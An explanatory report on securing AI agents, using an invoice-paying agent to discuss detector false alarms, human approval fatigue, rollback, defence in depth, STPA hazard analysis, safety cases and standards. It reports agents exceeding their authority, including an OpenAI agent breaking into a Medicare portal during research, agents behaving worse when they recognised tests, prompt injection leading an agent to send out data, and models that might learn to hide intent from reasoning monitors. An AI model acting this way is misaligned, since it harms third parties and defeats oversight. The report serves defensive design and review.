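Suppose a large operator's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are malicious, and a detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious actions but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

- **True alarms:** 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- **False alarms:** 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- **Share of alarms that are true:** 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1 per cent

The detector correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless actions, yet 99 out of 100 alarms are false because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours of work a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would save 900 checks a day, while raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add one true alarm every ten days.

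Real detectors can be much worse than this one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges a programming agent's actions before they run. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. At the measured rates, the operator in the example would get about 4,000 false alarms a day and eight true ones.

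A second check on flagged actions can reduce false alarms. In Anthropic's classifier, a fast filter flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, then a slower one reasons about each flagged action and clears most of the harmless ones. But the slower filter also clears some dangerous actions, raising the share missed overall from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

It also helps to resolve most alarms without a person. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. The software involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. An operator can group the remaining alarms by agent, since thirty alarms from one agent in an hour are probably one problem. The operator can then start with those that could cause the largest losses, handling a blocked payment before an unusual document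 search.

The manufacturing company has fewer actions to monitor, so its task is easier. At 200 invoices a day and six steps per invoice, the detector in the example would raise about one false alarm a day, which a clerk can check. But if a real attack comes once a year, the clerk will see more than 400 false alarms for each real one, and may no longer be reading them carefully when it arrives.

### Which actions need approval

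Some actions are too risky to leave to a detector. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise requiring human approval for actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions these are, not the agent, because a hijacked agent could classify a fraudulent payment as routine.

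For the invoice agent, the company can ask whether an action is costly, whether it is irreversible and whether it affects anyone outside.

| Action | Costly | Irreversible | Outward-facing | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the contract archive | No | No | No | None |
| Send the standard confirmation to the address on file | No | Yes | Yes | None, because the text and address are fixed |
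| Pay 300 euros against a purchase order | No | Often | Yes | None, but a clerk reviews the day's payments |
| Pay 18,400 euros against a purchase order | Yes | Often | Yes | Maria |
| Ask for a change to a vendor's account number | Yes | Once money has left | No | A clerk who first phones the vendor |

The last request looks like harmless office work, but it determines where every later payment goes.

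### What people approve

Approval protects the company only if the person approving reads the request. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presents, which suggests they think harder about plans than about single commands.

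To find out how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm observe 1,053 paid testers at work with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

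Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with the classifier by default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked on other people's code, and people may be more careful with their own. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent is far too low for approval to be a reliable safeguard.

Two smaller studies found more careful behaviour. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged requests in email, document and procurement tasks.

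| Study | People | Bad requests shown | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

A "bad request" means something different in each study. Yan's bad requests include calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but most participants were happy to allow. Still, people did worst by far in the study where bad requests were rare, and such requests are even rarer at a real company. Human approval therefore probably works less well in daily use than the two smaller studies suggest.

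Fatigue is one reason human review fails. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

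More approval requests can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, the safest policy is to request approval for fewer actions than possible. This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment on people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

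### Better prompts and fewer of them

A reviewer who reads every word of an approval request may still lack the facts needed to decide. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy all the invoice lines into a file and ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer sees no reason in the request to refuse.

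The researchers compared four kinds of prompt, each shown to 20 people. People approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, and 43 per cent when it gave the exact details. Adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps lowered this to 33 per cent. The fourth prompt contained the same facts as the log but connected them in one sentence, for example by saying that the attachment was built from raw invoice lines, and approvals fell to 24 per cent.

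Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further improvement from changing the log to a sentence might be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The better prompts also took longer to read, 33 seconds compared with 16 for the shortest, and people rejected slightly more legitimate requests. The sentence has to come from software that tracks which data went into the file, not from the agent. In a separate test, the researchers' tracking software detected 89 per cent of violations.

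Setting rules in advance could reduce the number of approval prompts, but Yan's study showed no sign that it made people safer. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. The group blocked about 40 per cent of overreach, compared with 60 per cent in the group that had to decide on every action. The size of the difference is uncertain because one researcher ran the study and part of the rules group joined later without random assignment.

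Technical limits reduce approval prompts more reliably, since nobody has to approve an action that can't do harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. Having fewer prompts is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

The company can change who handles the few remaining approvals and how. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, flagging careless approvals and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approving. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on paying invoices quickly should not approve them. The company could also occasionally plant false invoices, as Anthropic planted commands, to measure how many its clerks catch.

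A classifier could replace some approvals, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's classifier judges programming commands. It would not have information about, for example, a paper supplier changing banks last month, which a clerk can find out by phone.

### Undoing what went wrong

Recovery is much easier if the company designs actions to be reversible. The payment tool can hold orders until four in the afternoon, so that a clerk who spots a double payment at noon can cancel it. "Deleting" a contract can mean moving it to an archive for 30 days. The vendor database can keep old versions of each record, and the company can keep earlier versions of the agent's software and instructions in case an update goes wrong. Returning to an earlier version, called rollback, restores data and programs, but it cannot recall money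 that has left the bank or an email that someone has read.

If the agent pays a fraudster, the order of the response matters.

1. **Stop the agent.** Staff block its payments at the bank and its network connections, using controls outside the agent's software, because that software may be part of the problem.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** This includes tokens that other services still hold.
3. **Save the evidence.** Someone copies the logs, memory and context window before anyone wipes or restarts the server.
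4. **Limit the loss.** The company asks the bank to recall the payment and restores altered records.
5. **Look for other cases.** The same false note or converter error may have affected earlier invoices.
6. **Tell the people affected.** These may be vendors, the bank or the owner of a system the agent entered.

The last step should not wait for the fifth, which can take weeks. Shutting down also causes losses if invoices go unpaid, so clerks need to know how to pay them by hand. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to test their response procedures before they need them.

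### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had given a research task about medical spending to an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without logging in. It read parts of program files and settings and wrote a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises emails and messages, tabled in parliament on 23 November, that show how long the response took.

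| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notices the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
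| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

A misuse classifier would hardly have helped, because a question about medical spending is harmless. A check on the agent's actions would have had a better chance of catching the break-in, since running commands on someone else's server has little to do with looking up statistics. Nothing stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI's logs were good enough to reconstruct the break-in, but nobody had been watching for it, and the company found it only when it searched billions of old runs after the Hugging Face incident.

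OpenAI then waited 29 days before telling the Australians. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him calling the response "not good enough" and saying it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

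The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or login details. Services Australia rated the impact as low on 15 September, though three days later it was still checking its logs against OpenAI's account. But the flaw stayed open for 88 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Services Australia closed it five days after OpenAI wrote to them. If OpenAI had sent even an incomplete warning in August, the agency could have closed it about a month sooner.

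The Australian side also lost time because the email sat unread in a general inbox, and nine days passed before it reached the prime minister's office. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. An organisation that wants early warnings therefore has to publish an address that someone reads every day and decide beforehand who else must be told.

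OpenAI says it now monitors training runs as they happen and raises an alarm when a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. It told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. Finding the old cases has been far more expensive. By October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more cases.

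## Judging whether the defences are good enough

The manufacturing company now has payment limits, a policy check, filters, a log and people who approve large payments. Each of these misses something, so the company has to judge whether they are good enough together. Combining them follows the principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adopts this principle and cites the Hugging Face break-in as the reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. The extra layers help less if they fail on the same attacks.

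### Three layers that each miss 10 per cent

Suppose a filter, a monitor and a clerk each miss 10 per cent of fraudulent invoices. If their misses are independent, a fraudulent invoice that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor or the clerk. The share that gets past all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose 5 per cent of fraudulent invoices defeat all three layers at once, perhaps because they look exactly like a real supplier's. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall, so it misses a smaller share, *x*, of the other 95 per cent. If the misses among those are independent, the calculation is:

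- **One layer:** 0.05 + 0.95*x* = 0.10, so *x* ≈ 0.0526
- **All three layers:** 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5 per cent

About 50 out of 1,000 fraudulent invoices get through instead of one. The company would not notice the difference by measuring each layer's miss rate, which is 10 per cent in both cases. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the combined miss rate only from 5.01 to 5.00 per cent. A fourth layer that misses 10 per cent of attacks regardless of what the others miss would lower it to 0.5 per cent.

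Even these rates assume that the fraudster picks attacks at random and does not simply repeat one that works.

AI systems offer many opportunities for layers to fail together.

| Shared cause | What fails together | More independent protection |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor runs on the same model as the agent | Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor | Ordinary software that compares account numbers |
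| All layers read the converter's text | The agent, the filter and the clerk see the same false amount | A clerk who opens the original PDF |
| One administrator account controls every layer | An intruder can change the policy and switch off the monitor | Limits that only the bank can change |
| Staff are under time pressure | Clerks approve payments and dismiss alarms without reading them | A daily payment limit |

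Training can also make two layers of defence fail together. Some monitors read a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises against showing this reasoning to the automated graders that reward a model during training. Otherwise the model might learn to keep those signs out of its reasoning while still misbehaving. Training would then have failed to correct the misbehaviour, and the monitor would miss it.

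To look for shared causes, the company can run the same 1,000 attacks against each layer separately. If 100 get past each layer and the layers fail independently, about one should get past all three. If 50 do, the layers share a weakness, and the company can read those 50 invoices to find it.

### What a clean test record shows

Such a test covers only the attacks the company thought of. Published prompt-injection defences have performed much worse against adaptive attacks, in which attackers study the defence before choosing their inputs.

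Ordinary errors are easier to measure, but measuring rare ones takes many trials. If the agent makes a certain error with probability *p* on each invoice, the chance of seeing no such errors in *n* invoices is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* invoices without that error, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

For example, 300 invoices without a double payment put the rate below 1 per cent. At 200 invoices a day, that could still mean almost two double payments a day. To show that the agent makes fewer than one double payment a year, the company would need about 219,000 invoices without one, which is three years' worth. An update to the model would restart the count. The rule also assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of the real ones, so thousands of copies of one tidy invoice count for little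 more than a single trial.

Tests are weaker still if a model behaves differently when it recognises one. In September 2026, OpenAI told developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express. This shows that a leading developer is worried, but not how often the behaviour occurs. The Hugging Face break-in is more direct evidence, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. They evidently recognised that they were being tested and behaved worse because of it. A model that behaves well only during tests would be harder to detect, because it would pass them.

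Tests can also miss failures for simpler reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI attributes the failures to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so this case does not show that the model recognised the tests. The company used the failures to build new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

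The manufacturing company can make its tests harder to recognise by giving test invoices real vendors' names and layouts and mixing them into ordinary work. It still needs a way to find failures nobody has thought to test for.

### A hazard analysis of the payment step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause harm, including when all its parts work as designed. It treats harm as a result of inadequate control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that the method is widely used in aviation, rail and the car industry. The example below applies its four steps to the procurement agent's payments.

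**1. Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome the company wants to avoid, such as paying money it does not owe or paying a supplier late. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard here is a payment order for a debt that does not exist or that the company has already paid. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the system must order payments only for unpaid debts.

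**2. Control structure.** The analyst maps who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. Maria delegates the task and approves large payments. The agent requests each payment, and the policy decision point allows or refuses it. The payment tool holds orders until 4 p.m., then sends them to the bank. When the bank reports a payment, the software changes the purchase order from "open" to "paid".

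**3. Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways.

| Problem with the payment request | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The agent never requests payment of a valid invoice |
| It causes a hazard | The agent requests payment of an invoice that the company has already paid |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent requests payment before the warehouse confirms delivery |
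| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends |

**4. Causes.** The analyst then asks what could cause each unsafe action. Suppose the agent requests payment of the paper supplier's 18,400 euros in the morning, and the supplier's reminder arrives at noon. The agent has no record of the invoice, because the company removed its memory to keep out false notes, so it requests payment again. The purchase order is still open, because the payment tool is holding the first payment until four. The amount and account are correct and the total is within the daily limit, so the policy decision point allows the second payment. Maria sees a request that matches an open purchase order and approves it.

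The delay and the missing memory were each sensible protections, but together they hid the first payment even though nothing malfunctioned. The company can fix this by having the payment tool mark the purchase order "pending" as soon as it accepts a request. The policy decision point can then block any further request against that order until a clerk has looked at both requests.

The security version, STPA-Sec, follows the same steps but also considers who might deliberately create one of the causes. A dishonest supplier who noticed the delay could send a reminder a few hours after every invoice. Marking the order "pending" would stop this too. It would not stop an employee who can change a purchase order from "paid" back to "open", so the company also has to restrict who can make that change.

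The traditional alternative is to list each component's possible faults, their effects and the protections against them.

| Component | Fault | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF converter | Misreads the amount | Wrong payment | Comparison with the purchase order |
| Model | Follows hidden instructions | Request to pay a fraudster | Account number from the vendor records |
| Policy decision point | Stops working | Late payments | Clerks pay by hand |
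| Payment tool | Resends an order after a lost connection | Double payment | Unique number for each order |

This list is quicker to make, and the company can attach a failure rate to each fault. It includes a double payment, but only one caused by a faulty tool. The unique number would not stop the agent from paying the noon reminder, because its second request would get a new number. A careful engineer might have noticed this problem without STPA, but STPA makes the engineer ask what information each controller has when it acts.

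### From hazards to enforced rules

The findings are of little use if they are written only into the agent's standing instructions, which the model may not follow. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, therefore use STPA to derive rules that separate software enforces at every tool call. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the harm comes from combining two actions, reading the calendar and sending email, that are harmless on their own.

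They sort the rules into four kinds, which would also suit the payment step:

- **Block:** payments to any account that is not in the vendor records.
- **Require:** marking the purchase order "pending" after every accepted request.
- **Allow without asking:** a first payment of up to 500 euros against an open order.
- **Ask a person:** a second payment against the same order, which may be legitimate if the paper comes in two deliveries.

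Doshi and colleagues then described their calendar agent in a formal language and had a program check every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the rules were left out, and found none when they were included. This is stronger evidence than a clean test record because it did not rely on someone choosing the right test cases. But the result applies to the formal description, and a mistake in that description could hide a leak in the real tools. The software to enforce the rules in real agents had been planned but not built.

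The evidence that STPA prevents incidents is promising but thin. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Had Google known of these defects from the start, it would probably have avoided at least four major incidents, though that estimate relies on hindsight. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied STPA and other methods to AI developers' internal use of their models, and identified dangerous scenarios that current risk frameworks do not address. No hazard analysis can show that it has found every hazard, and the researchers warn that their scenarios, many of which a language model proposed, are candidates and not a complete list.

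### Claim, argument and evidence

Somebody still has to decide whether the company has dealt with the hazards well enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases. Part of one for the invoice agent might look like this:

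- **Claim:** Until the company next changes the agent or its tools, the agent cannot cause the company to pay out more than 60,000 euros a day.
- **Argument:** The agent can move money only through one bank login. The bank refuses orders above the login's daily limit. Nobody who can change the agent can also change the limit.
- **Evidence:** The bank has confirmed the limit in writing and refused a trial payment above it. The company has a current list of the people who may change it.

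A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument. The agent might have access to a forgotten second login, or the bank might not count foreign payments towards the limit. The company has to rule out each defeater or accept it as a residual risk.

This claim holds whether or not the model resists prompt injection, so the company can defend it without testing the model. A claim that the agent never pays a false invoice would depend on imperfect test results. The safety case is therefore stronger if its most important claims rest on limits outside the model. The company's owners must still decide whether a possible loss of 60,000 euros a day is acceptable.

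### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that scheming requires a model both to understand its own circumstances (situational awareness) and to be able to act as stealthily as the most skilled people. As evidence, it cited tests in which the model fell short.

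In 2026 six outside reviewers examined a DeepMind safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewers could not tell what system the case covered. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model with its surrounding software, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The two could differ greatly in how much harm they can do.

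The environment was also unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment" but gave few details of which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The users could have been a few researchers or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

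They also found counterexamples to DeepMind's argument. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. Both incidents happened without stealth, through access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls. They show that one mistaken change can cause severe harm under normal human oversight, which DeepMind had treated as sufficient against all but the most skilled people. Because both were accidents, they do not show that a scheming model could do the same undetected.

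Barrett and colleagues judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They thought behavioural tests alone could not justify such a high-stakes decision.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research. They also had little contact with the company, which may have some of the missing descriptions internally. They praised the case as unusually explicit and regarded its gaps as typical of the field. The gaps are still serious, because nobody can tell whether a safety case applies to a particular use without knowing which tools and oversight it assumes.

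### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. These runs train the most advanced models by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying the company already writes safety cases before runs it expects to increase capability significantly.

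The documents cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to 卜's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately start the procedure for pausing all affected runs.

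A safety case would have been useful in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package store. It would have claimed that the agents had no internet access, and the discovery would have contradicted that claim. OpenAI might still not have stopped the tests, since staff saw some of the warning signs at the time and let the tests continue.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning runs, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, so the manufacturing company could not rely on them for a safety case for its invoice agent. OpenAI has since proposed a broader rule, under which developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. It left open how anyone would enforce the rule.

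### Who should argue against the case

A safety case is prone to bias because its author usually starts with the conclusion that the system is safe. People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe, and an author whose employer wants to launch a product has another reason to find the evidence sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before its models escaped their test environment. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. A required safety case might have put the warning on record, but the same executives could have approved a reassuring one.

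Independent review is the usual reply to this objection. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy by writing three counter-cases against important parts of the argument. In one, they challenged the comparison between AI systems and human employees because AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and the people who check them get tired and rushed. The reviewers recorded their concerns separately before discussing them, so that the first opinion would not influence the rest. They were assessing the value of their own method, but the missing descriptions they identified are specific enough for others to check.

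OpenAI's dissent report is a weaker form of review. A colleague from another team can catch errors that the author has stopped noticing, but both work for the same company and face the same release date, so their misses are not independent in the sense used in the earlier calculation.

Outside reviewers avoid some of this pressure but depend on the developer for access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to complement its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or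 Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

One round of such a review on DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's work. The manufacturing company could instead give its own safety case to an employee who gains nothing from launching the agent, and allow them a day to argue that the agent should not pay invoices. The employee could start by asking the bank for a list of every login that can move the company's money.

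## Standards, laws and measures across society

The manufacturing company can limit its agent's bank login, but other firms trained the model and wrote the PDF converter. Some of the people a mistake could hurt had no say in those choices. Contracts, standards and laws divide the safety work among these parties, but they leave gaps.

### Who is responsible for which part

| Party | In the procurement example | What it controls | What it cannot see or change |
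|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The firm that trained the LLM | Training, tests of the model, the signed weights | The company's permissions and vendor records |
| Software vendor | The converter's supplier | The converter's code and updates | What the agent does with the text |
| Deploying organisation | The manufacturing company | Permissions, payment limits, logs, approval rules | The model's training data |
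| User | Maria | The tasks she delegates and the payments she approves | Most of what the agent reads |
| Third party | A paper supplier, or a stranger whose server the agent enters | Nothing | Whether an agent is involved at all |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote their advice on designing agents mainly for developers, and their advice on deploying and operating agents for vendors and operators. The manufacturing company built its own agent around another firm's model, so both sets of advice apply to it.

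Suppose an intruder breaks into the converter's supplier and sends out an altered update. The converter adds hidden instructions to the invoice text, and the model follows them. The agent then emails the whole contract archive to a stranger, and the paper supplier's prices reach a competitor.

The converter's supplier should have protected its updates. The developer could perhaps have trained the model to resist better, but no developer can promise that a model will always resist. The company let the agent read every contract and write to any address, and the company could have changed both settings without anyone's help. Maria probably did nothing wrong, because nothing on her screen showed the email. The company is therefore mostly responsible for the size of the leak, even though the supplier's failure started it. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk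 ownership in their policies, which is easier to do before an incident.

If the paper supplier's contract has a confidentiality clause, the supplier can make a claim under it. The owner of a website that the agent breaks into has no contract with anyone in the chain, and so depends on the law and on what the other parties do voluntarily. Services Australia was in this position when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

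### A finished standard and two unfinished ones

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Its 13 principles range from staff awareness and design to the disposal of old models and data. The code gives duties to developers, operators and those who control the data, and covers communication with "affected entities", people who are affected by a system but may never use it. The European standards body ETSI then turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

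EN 304 223 is also voluntary, but a company can make it binding on a supplier by contract, as the manufacturing company could with the converter's supplier. The contract should still name specific measures, because two firms can both claim to follow a broad principle while protecting their software very differently.

The American counterparts are less advanced. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a general list of security outcomes, and a profile lists the priorities among them for a particular field. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of a profile for AI. According to *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Goodwin notes that the profile is voluntary for most organisations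 but that customers and regulators tend to think better of those that follow such guidance.

NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. In November, the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft.

NIST's second project, control overlays for AI systems, would be more useful to an engineer. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, such as event logging and least privilege. A baseline is a standard selection of controls from that catalogue, and an overlay adapts the selection to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance.

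A January outline from NIST (2026) contains sample entries for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts machine failures or scores job applicants. The entry for least privilege looks roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| Already in the baseline for moderate-impact systems | Yes |
| When it applies | Continuously |
| Assumption | The AI system may use the organisation's existing access management |
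| Added guidance | Give users, services, models and data pipelines the minimum access they need, and consider a separate identity for each training pipeline, running model and monitoring agent |
| Related attacks | Two entries in NIST's taxonomy |

The control stays the same, and the overlay explains how to apply it to AI. An overlay for the invoice agent might add that the agent needs its own bank login, with limits that the bank enforces.

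Some of the sample guidance would not apply to agents. One entry recommends that software check incoming data for system commands much as it checks for SQL injection. That may work for a model that reads sensor data, but for an agent that reads invoices, it relies on the comparison with SQL injection that David C called dangerous.

NIST planned an overview and four overlays under the number IR 8605, with the overlay for agents last. It intended to publish drafts of the overview and the first overlay by the quarter that ended in June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* announced the project's new name but still offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. A company that deploys an agent today therefore has no overlay to follow, although it can apply the underlying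 controls.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main security duties do not apply yet and may never apply to the invoice agent. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the duties. High-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it up throughout their life:

- **Accuracy:** the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by what measure.
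- **Robustness:** the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from dealing with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are possible methods.
- **Cybersecurity:** the system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, altered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

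For a high-risk system, these duties would cover both safety errors, such as the double payment, and security threats, such as a fraudster's hidden instructions. But the law sets no numerical thresholds, so whether a model that resists 99.8 per cent of injection attempts is "appropriately" secure depends on the circumstances. The Commission has yet to encourage the benchmarks that would help decide this.

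High-risk systems include those used for employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Paying invoices is not on the list. If the same company used the same model to screen job applicants, that system would be high-risk, and the company would probably have to meet the Article 15 duties itself because it built the system.

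The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law, such as those in medical devices. White & Case attributes the delay partly to still-unfinished technical standards.

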